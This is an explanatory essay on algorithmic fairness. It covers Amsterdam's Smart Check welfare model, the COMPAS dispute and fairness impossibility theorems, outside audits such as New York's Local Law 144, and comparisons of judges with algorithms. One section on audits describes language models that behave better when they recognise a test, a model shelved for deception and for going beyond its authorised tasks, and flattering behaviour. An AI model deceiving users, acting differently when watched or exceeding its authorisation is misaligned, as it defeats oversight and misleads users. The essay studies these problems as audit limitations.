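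The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019. At the time, caseworkers read every welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening and flag fewer people with greater accuracy. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

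Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits, to score each application, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect.

### Four measures of one model

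The model either flags an application or does not, and the application either is or is not worth investigating, so there are four possible results. Lighthouse Reports published figures on the model's first version for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. This table converts them into results per 1,000 people in each group.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and worth investigating | 209 | 354 |
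| Flagged, but not worth investigating | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, though worth investigating | 261 | 243 |
| Not flagged, and not worth investigating | 393 | 226 |

These numbers yield at least four measures of fairness. Each is a percentage, but the percentages are of different things.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flags, as a share of the whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
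| False positive share | Wrong flags, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags, as a share of the people not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants are worse off on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The size of the gap also varies among the first three. A non-Dutch applicant is 29 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged if the comparison covers everyone, but 70 percent more likely if it covers only people whose applications were in order.

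Both complaints are accurate. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, 44 percent of non-Dutch applicants were flagged, compared with 26 percent of Dutch applicants. But flagged Dutch applicants were more likely than flagged non-Dutch applicants to have done nothing wrong, so investigating them was more likely to waste time and bother someone needlessly.

### The COMPAS dispute

The same disagreement had already caused a public argument in the United States. COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. ProPublica compared false positive rates and found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black people high risk almost twice as often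 as White people. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups, which was in effect a comparison of false discovery rates.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why both could be right. Take a group of N people with a base rate of p, so that pN of them have the trait the system is looking for. The system flags a certain share of those people, called the true positive rate (TPR), which makes pN × TPR right flags. The share of all flags that are right is the positive predictive value (PPV), or one minus the false discovery rate. For every right flag there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without the trait gives the false positive rate (FPR):

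FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

Smart Check's figures imply base rates of about 47 percent for Dutch applicants and 60 percent for non-Dutch applicants, and true positive rates of about 44 and 59 percent. For Dutch applicants, the formula gives a false positive rate of (0.47/0.53) × (0.396/0.604) × 0.444, or about 26 percent. For non-Dutch applicants, it gives (0.597/0.403) × (0.333/0.667) × 0.592, or about 44 percent. The match with the observed rates is not evidence for or against the model, because the formula only rearranges the counts in the first table and holds for any set of flags.

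In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants reoffended. Suppose a program identifies the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its high-risk ratings are equally likely to be right for both. The last two terms of the formula are then the same for both groups, but p/(1 − p) is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for White defendants. The false positive rate must therefore be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants, regardless of the developers' intent.

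If two groups have different base rates, and a system's flags are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, then at least one of the positive predictive value, the false positive rate and the true positive rate must differ between the groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem about scores instead of flags. They considered three conditions. First, the score is calibrated in each group, so that 30 percent of the people in each group with a score of 0.30 have the trait. Second, people who have the trait get the same average score, a, in both groups. Third, people who lack the trait get the same average score, b, in both groups.

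Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = pa + (1 − p)b. If this holds for two different values of p, the only solution is a = 1 and b = 0, which means the score is perfectly accurate. All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Their proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies equally to a judge or a caseworker who estimates risks by hand.

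### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out perfect equality on every measure at once, but a better model can narrow all the gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it writes that reducing bias on one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition".

Suppose the city had found new information that halved Smart Check's wrong flags in both groups without changing the correct ones.

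| Gap between the groups | First model | With half the wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 points | 16.5 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 9.0 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 4.7 points |

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give a general reason why this is possible. They show that for a yes-or-no outcome (coded 1 or 0) and a score that is calibrated over the whole population, a weighted sum of the gaps in calibration and the gaps in average scores equals a fixed total. That total is the score's mean squared error (the average of (score − outcome)²) multiplied by the difference between one group's share of the people with a yes outcome and its share of the people with a no outcome.

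If Amsterdam's two groups were equally large, non-Dutch applicants would make up 56 percent of the people worth investigating and 43 percent of the rest, a difference of 0.13. For a calibrated score with a mean squared error of 0.20, the different kinds of unfairness would then add up to 0.026 (0.13 times 0.20). Cutting the error to 0.10 would halve that total. A correction that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one measure to another, and one that makes the score less accurate increases the total.

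When Elzayn and Goldin tried standard fairness corrections on the COMPAS data, lowering one gap tended to raise another, and the total tended to grow. So Lighthouse Reports is right about what commonly happens when developers adjust a model without giving it better information. A small total also does not guarantee that every gap is small, because a gap against one group can cancel out a gap against the other in the total.

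An equal result can also make some people worse off without helping anybody. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which two groups have base rates of 50 and 30 percent, and the group with the higher base rate has more false positives. The paper equalises the two false positive rates at 26.9 percent by lowering the threshold for the other group. This wrongly flags more people in that group and does nothing for those wrongly flagged in the first.

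Chouldechova also considered lowering COMPAS's false positive rate for Black defendants to the White rate while keeping high-risk ratings equally reliable for both groups. The program would then have to miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who reoffended. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let the ratings differ in reliability, for example by using a different threshold for each group. But a court that used separate thresholds would treat defendants with the same score differently because of their race.

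All of these calculations assume that the base rates are correct, but they may be wrong. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the records contain only the crimes that the police connect to somebody. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, the police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. Suppose that 60 percent of both groups reoffended, and the police caught 85 percent of the Black reoffenders and 65 percent of the White ones. The records would show rates of 51 and 39 percent, the same as in Broward County, even though both groups reoffended at the same rate. Nobody knows whether anything like this happened there, and a fairness test that uses the same records cannot detect it.

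Amsterdam had this problem too. Its labels came from earlier investigations, and the city admitted that deciding whether an application was "investigation worthy" involved subjective judgment. If investigators had been quicker to find fault with foreigners, that would explain some of the difference between 47 and 60 percent.

### Which measure should a city choose?

The right measure depends on what happens to people after they are flagged, and the theorem does not identify it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false positive rates for decisions to detain people, because each false positive is a detained person who would not have offended. For a screening test that leads only to a second look, it may matter more to miss the same small share of cases in each group. A doctor who applies one threshold to every patient's risk score needs the score to be calibrated.

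Amsterdam chose the false positive share because officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because a city only has to investigate the people the model flags. To calculate the false positive rate, it also has to find out how many of the people the model didn't flag had made mistakes.

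But equal false positive shares do not mean that blameless applicants in each group face the same risk of being flagged. If the model had wrongly flagged 15 percent of each group in the tested sample, the false positive rate (the share of blameless applicants who are flagged) would have been 28 percent for Dutch applicants and 37 percent for non-Dutch applicants, because a smaller proportion of the non-Dutch applicants were blameless. Someone who has filled in the form correctly would probably care more about the false positive rate.

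### Smart Check passes its test, then fails

The city's analysts tested the first model in May 2022, the same month that City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) warned officials that AI systems could spread existing biases on a large scale. Investigators reviewed recent applications that the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

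The analysts also tested the caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city gave some training records more weight than others. Suppose the records contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 are worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 are. The analysts weight the first 40 by 1.25 and the second 60 by 0.83, so that each set counts as about 50 records. They weight the remaining 60 Western records by 0.83 and the remaining 40 non-Western records by 1.25. Applicants worth investigating now make up half of each group's total weight, so the learning algorithm gains less by using characteristics that are more common among non-Western applicants. The city needed to know people's nationality to do this, although the model never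 received it.

After the city corrected only for nationality, Western and non-Western applicants had nearly the same false positive share in the next test. But the gap in the false discovery rate had grown. The gap in the false positive rate between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, had also grown. In internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. Amsterdam then announced in the *Researchworthiness* entry of the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than current practice "on almost all sensitive characteristics".

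In the spring and summer of 2023, the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, while the first model had wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants and men more often.

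Accounts of the pilot's other results conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mainly led to more investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems. The City of Amsterdam says on its research website that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no current caseworker results to compare it with.

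The sample that the city used to train and test the model was probably part of the problem. More than half of the training records were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. If 7 percent of new applications were worth investigating, and the first model kept the true and false positive rates it had for Dutch applicants, it would rightly flag 31 out of 1,000 applications and wrongly flag 241. The false discovery rate would rise from 40 to 89 percent without any change in the model. A higher threshold would have led to fewer wrong flags, as Lighthouse Reports points out, but the reversal of the gaps is harder to explain.

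A correction that works on adjusted data may not work on new people. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. This appeared to remove a disparity on the usual measures, but when they used data from audit studies instead, a gap of about 10 percent remained. Nobody has shown that Smart Check failed for the same reason.

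Chance may also have played a part. Suppose that half of 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about once in six trials. If the rates were 20 and 24.4 percent, the chance of a difference at least as large as that would be about one in thirty. So although the pilot's results worried the city, the pilot may have been too small to show whether the model treated men and women differently.

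Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He wanted about another year to test and improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

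### What the testing achieved

Amsterdam behaved well compared with the other governments and police forces that knew about bias in their software. Its first test showed a large disparity before the model had affected anyone's application, and a small live pilot then revealed problems that the earlier tests had missed. Officials published what they were doing and stopped when they could not rule out discrimination. Any harm the pilot did was unintended in a stronger sense than the harm done in Sweden or by the British police, because Amsterdam's officials had looked for it and acted on what they found.

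They also let outsiders examine the algorithm. European privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so officials ran the journalists' code on the real data and sent back the totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains. The journalists discovered the gap for parents this way. They had to trust the city to some extent, since they could not check the totals against the records, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

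But the same history also shows the risk of relying on one good result. If Amsterdam had skipped the live pilot, it could have introduced the corrected model across the city with a favourable bias test to show to critics. The test showed only that one measure was roughly equal between certain groups in a certain sample, so the model could still have treated other groups unequally, or the same groups a year later.

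Before the pilot, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in particular postcodes. Suppose a model wrongly flags 5 percent of Dutch men, 15 percent of Dutch women, 15 percent of foreign men and 5 percent of foreign women. If the four groups are equally large, the rate is 10 percent for men, women, Dutch people and foreigners. A test that compares men with women and Dutch people with foreigners would find no difference. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites work by Kearns and colleagues showing that audits of a few subgroups can miss unfairness to others. Testing every combination does not fully solve the problem, because the groups soon become too small to distinguish discrimination from chance.

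A better pilot would have been longer, with caseworkers and the model screening the same applications separately. Investigators could then have checked every application that either had flagged and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which had flagged what. That would have cost more and subjected more blameless people to an investigation, which is a real objection when they are waiting for money to live on. De Koning's extra year might have settled whether the gaps were real, but only by continuing to score applicants with a model that might be treating them unfairly.

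Stopping also left bias in place, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. One answer is that the city had proposed the model as an improvement but had not shown that it was one.

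### A fair version of the wrong system

Some of Smart Check's critics did not think better results would have justified it. Fifteen benefit recipients and advocates sat on the Participation Council, which advised the city on welfare. Their objections led the designers to drop several variables, including age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that analysing every applicant's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

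In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025), a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, makes a broader version of this argument. Narayanan asks whether, if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, it would be just to lock people up because of crimes they might commit. People have long debated that question, and equal error rates do not resolve it. A defendant may also object that the score is hard to understand or challenge, and this objection does not depend on other defendants' scores.

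The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that some people regard algorithmic fairness as comparative. When used to test for bias, all four of Amsterdam's measures compare one group's figure with another's. A model that flagged 90 percent of the blameless applicants in each group would have equal false positive rates.

A measure that compares groups also does not show whether a system works. Narayanan describes Retorio, a tool that analyses video interviews and gave the same recording a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. He argues that such products may be little better than random number generators, yet their sellers can advertise that the products have passed tests for bias. A lottery that flagged 30 percent of Amsterdam's applicants at random would flag equal shares of Dutch and non-Dutch people and have equal false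 positive rates for both groups. A buyer who checked only those two measures would find the lottery fairer than Smart Check.

Narayanan and his co-authors have described error rates as diagnostics that can alert people to discrimination in the wider system, but that developers should not treat as targets. That seems right for COMPAS and Smart Check. Their false positive rates showed that blameless people in one group were wrongly flagged more often, which was worth knowing even though a different measure could be made to look equal.

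Part of the objection to Smart Check can also be tested, namely whether the model found more mistakes with fewer needless investigations, though the pilot did not produce a convincing answer. Politicians and voters should decide whether a city may use other people's past behaviour to choose whom to suspect. Amsterdam's elected council members learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin, after officials had worked on it for years.

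De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to look for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model would also make mistakes, and the four measures would still give conflicting results about who was worse off. But a false positive would mean that someone who did not qualify got a letter offering help. Missing someone who did qualify would be the more serious error, so the city would have reason to compare groups by how many eligible people the model failed to find.

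## What do audits catch, and what do they miss?

An audit is a structured examination, by insiders or outsiders, of a system's behaviour or records against a stated standard. What auditors can find depends heavily on what they can see. Because Amsterdam ran journalists' code on its own records, the journalists were able to discover that the city's welfare model treated parents differently. Few organisations give outsiders that much access.

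### Outputs, records and the model itself

Auditors can test a system without its owner's cooperation by giving it inputs and studying its outputs. Researchers did this with identical Facebook advertisements and with résumés that differed only in the name. Such a test can prove that a system treats matching cases differently, and the owner doesn't choose the inputs. But it covers only the cases the auditors thought of, and it seldom reveals why the system treats them differently. Software like Workday's is also hard to test this way because it sends its scores to employers, not applicants.

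Records show how a system treated real people. The hospital software never received a patient's race, so a test with invented patients who differed only in race would have found no bias. Obermeyer and colleagues needed medical records to find it. But records also contain the mistakes of the people who kept them.

Full access to a model lets auditors look for the causes of a disparity. They can change an input, retrain the model on another label, or remove part of it, and see whether the disparity disappears. Karvonen and Marks did this when they removed information about race from a language model's internal numbers. Auditors with full access still need records. They could have learned from the hospital software's complete formula that it predicted costs, but not that hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

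Companies often resist giving auditors full access because it could expose trade secrets. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise that other researchers have proposed. The company would keep the model on its own computers, and auditors could run any test they like through an interface without seeing the parameters.

### What happened after researchers named companies

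Even an outside audit can change a product if the auditors publish the company's name. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the *Gender Shades* test of programs that guess a person's sex, using the same 1,270 photographs, and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First study | August 2018 |
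|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first study released new versions within seven months of it. Amazon and Kairos still had error rates close to those the study had found for the other three, though they should have improved too if the whole industry had been getting better. This is fairly good evidence that publicity led to the corrections, but it comes from only five companies, and nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier. The three companies also knew what kind of photographs the researchers used, so their products may have improved less on other pictures.

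### The arithmetic of New York City's audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on their websites, and tell candidates about the tool. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software.

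The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), issued by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, requires auditors to calculate a selection rate for each sex and for each racial or ethnic group. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the rate of the most-selected group to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.42/0.60, or 0.70.

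US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a convention called the four-fifths rule. A ratio of 0.70 would raise suspicion but not settle a case. In *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) quote the EEOC's description of the rule as "merely a rule of thumb" and complain that computer scientists often mistake it for the law. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

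The four-fifths rule does not account for sample size. Suppose a tool gives every man and every woman the same 50 percent chance of selection. With 10 applicants of each sex, one sex's selection rate will be less than 0.8 times the other's in 56 percent of samples. With 100 of each, this falls to about 11 percent, and with 1,000 of each, to about one in a million. Small samples can also hide a real gap. If the true chances are 60 percent for men and 42 percent for women, the women's selection rate will be at least 0.8 times the men's in about 41 percent of samples of 10 men and 10 women.

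Small groups are hard to audit. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the selection rate from 50 to 40 percent with the usual statistical test, an auditor needs about 200 people from the smaller group, even if the other group is very large. If the smaller group makes up 2 percent of applicants, the auditor needs about 10,000 applications. The city's rule lets auditors leave out groups below 2 percent, as Paul Hastings' *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules* explains. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, employers omitted 20 percent of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

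The city also allows employers that use the same tool to pool their data. Pooling makes the samples larger, but the result describes an average across employers, and an employer that posts it may have contributed little or no data. Gerchick and colleagues found what appeared to be the same results in audits posted by several companies.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit from the law's first 16 months and found 116, in 44 documents. Three-quarters of the documents used data from real applicants. Another 16 percent used "test data", which the law permits when there are too few real applicants, and in the rest the source of the data was unclear. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores come out about equal for every group, no matter how the tool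 treats real applicants.

For tools that score applicants, the rule requires auditors to count how many people in each group score above the median, but employers set their own pass marks. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

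Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the ratios. In 83 percent of the audits, some of this information was missing. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45 of 120 and the ratio would be 0.75. If it selected all 20, the ratio would be 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The worst case is improbable, and the figure fell to 28 percent when they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others.

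Two studies measured how often the tools fall short, but one counted ratios and the other counted audits. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of the 386 ratios they examined, or 2.3 percent, were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53 percent of audits. A full audit covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and the 14 combinations of these, which makes 23 ratios. If 2.3 percent of ratios were below 0.8, and these were scattered at random, about 42 percent of full audits would contain at least one. So an employer that reports "98 percent of our ratios passed" and a critic who reports that half of all audits contain a failure could both be right.

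New York's law leaves out age and disability, so an auditor could follow it exactly without comparing older and younger applicants. Chien and colleagues list a case against the tutoring company iTutor, whose software allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The company settled with the EEOC.

### Employers decide whether the law applies to them

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 audits and 12 notices came from the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City. The sample came largely from companies that recruit at Cornell University, so it does not represent every kind of job.

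These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets the city's test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way.

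Suppose two employers rent the same program. One gives its score 50 percent of the weight in choosing candidates and divides the rest between interviews and references, so the law applies. The other gives the score and the interview 40 percent each. The law does not apply there because the score does not outweigh every other criterion. The program could be equally unfair to the applicants of both employers. Each employer decides whether the law covers its own use, and an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has one that the law does not cover, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

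Even an employer that the law clearly covers may prefer not to publish an audit. Fines go up to $1,500 a day for each violation, so an employer that owes one audit and never posts it risks at most $547,500 a year. If it posts a ratio below 0.8, it gives evidence to the EEOC and to rejected applicants, whose lawsuits could cost far more. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule, yet the published audits show almost no failures.

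Employers that disclosed nothing faced little risk of enforcement by the city. In June 2025 the agency's commissioner testified to a city council committee that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She added that it had not received many complaints.

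The New York State Comptroller audited the agency's work and published the results that December. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the operator told one caller to complain to the employer. A low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance if most complaints never reach the agency, and applicants who never learn that a tool scored them have no reason to call.

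The agency had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations, some involving doubts about the auditors' independence and the data. Neither review covered employers that had posted no audit.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about. That may change under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has a larger budget, more staff and a research division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

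### Who pays the auditor, and who picks the results?

Under Local Law 144, an auditor cannot have been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool, work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or have a financial interest in either, according to Perkins Coie's *NYC Adopts Final Rules for Law Governing Automated Employment Decision Tools*. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one next year. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when it had no race or sex data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this firm had failed a tool. The firm may have been lenient, or its clients may not have published the audits they failed.

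Employers can also choose which data to include. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the law lets an employer leave out certain periods as long as it discloses the choice. In the example of 10 men and 10 women with a real gap between them, a single hiring round gives the women an acceptable ratio about 41 percent of the time. If the employer can pick the best of three such rounds, the chance that at least one looks acceptable rises to about 80 percent. The employer could report that round accurately and still mislead the audit's readers. Choosing between fairness measures, as Amsterdam had to, offers similar opportunities to mislead.

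Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file their audits with the agency before using a tool, and that the agency keep all of them, including old ones, on a public website. Some employers now overwrite the previous audit when they post a new one. This public record would work better if employers also had to announce each audit before they knew its results, because they could not then quietly drop a bad one. These measures would not help with employers that decide the law does not cover them. The city could require those employers to file a short statement, which inspectors could check, of which tools they use and why they think the law does not apply.

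Better audits would also cost more. A larger sample takes longer to collect, and examining the model itself requires the vendor's help as well as the employer's, because the employer rarely owns the model. Local Law 144 does not regulate vendors, so they can refuse. A small firm that hires ten people a year could hardly produce a meaningful audit of its own decisions. It would make more sense for the vendor to pay for a thorough audit of the tool and for each large employer to check how its own settings change the results.

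### Can an audit detect deception?

A résumé-screening program gives an applicant the same score whether or not it is being audited, but a language model may behave differently in an audit because the wording of a test can reveal that it is a test. OpenAI's models behaved better when they recognised that they were being tested.

Suppose a model misleads users in 10 percent of ordinary tasks, but recognises 80 percent of an auditor's tests and answers those honestly. The auditor will measure a rate of 2 percent, the same as for a model that misleads users in 2 percent of tasks and never recognises a test. Adding more tests of the same kind would make the measurement more precise, but it would still understate the first model's rate.

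A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one, unless the auditors provoked it with a contrived instruction. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relayed an account that the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI's head of safety said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

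OpenAI's staff had full access to this model and the company could stop it, advantages that outside auditors of hiring tools lack. The decision also contrasts with the one in April 2025, when managers overrode testers' vague doubts and released the flattering update to GPT-4o. Formal tests of a model's honesty can evidently block a product with a great deal of money behind it, but their results don't show how many problems they missed in models that passed.

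Auditors can compare a model's reports with the logs of its ordinary work, so that there is no test for the model to recognise, but this works only for claims that a log can contradict. It could expose an agent that says it ran a check it never ran, but not one that gives a misleading reason for a choice. With full access, auditors could also search a model's internal numbers for a direction that tracks whether it is being tested, remove it as Karvonen and Marks did for race, and see whether the model becomes less honest. They could not be sure they had removed every trace of that information.

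Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, where misalignment means models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or training.

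METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If the main reason for reassurance is that a model has limited ability, that reassurance weakens as models become more capable, even if every test result stays the same. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

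## Do people do better, deciding alone or checking the machine?

Auditors usually compare a system with a standard, such as the four-fifths rule, and rarely with the people who would otherwise make the decisions. Software that fails the standard may still be fairer than those people. Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases of their own, and American employers favoured applicants with White-sounding names long before they used hiring software. When a city drops a flawed algorithm, the work usually goes back to staff whose decisions nobody has tested.

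### Judges and bail

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, based largely on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) tested whether an algorithm could predict this better than judges in New York.

Comparing the algorithm with judges is difficult because, when it would release someone a judge jailed, nobody knows what that defendant would have done if freed. The researchers dealt with this partly by relying on the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants.

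Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of them commit a crime. A strict judge releases 80, and 14 of them do. The algorithm picks 10 people to jail from the 90 whom the lenient judge released. The researchers know which of those 90 went on to commit a crime. If 7 of the 10 did, then 11 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 14 of the 80 whom the strict judge released.

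In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7 percent with the same share of defendants in jail, or cut the share in jail by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. They found that these gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

These figures are upper estimates for an untried policy of letting the algorithm decide. A judge may also care about something the algorithm does not predict. For example, a judge might release a single parent despite a moderate risk, and the comparison would count that as a bad prediction. The researchers checked some of these other aims, including preventing violent crime, but could not check them all.

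Later work supports the view that some judges predict badly. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* reports Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. This is a minimum, so it does not show that the other 80 percent predict well. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the bail study, add that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that the same judge's decisions vary from day to day. An algorithm would treat identical defendants the same way. But if it were wrong about some group, it would be wrong in every courtroom that used it, whereas a defendant today might draw a better judge.

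### Mortgages

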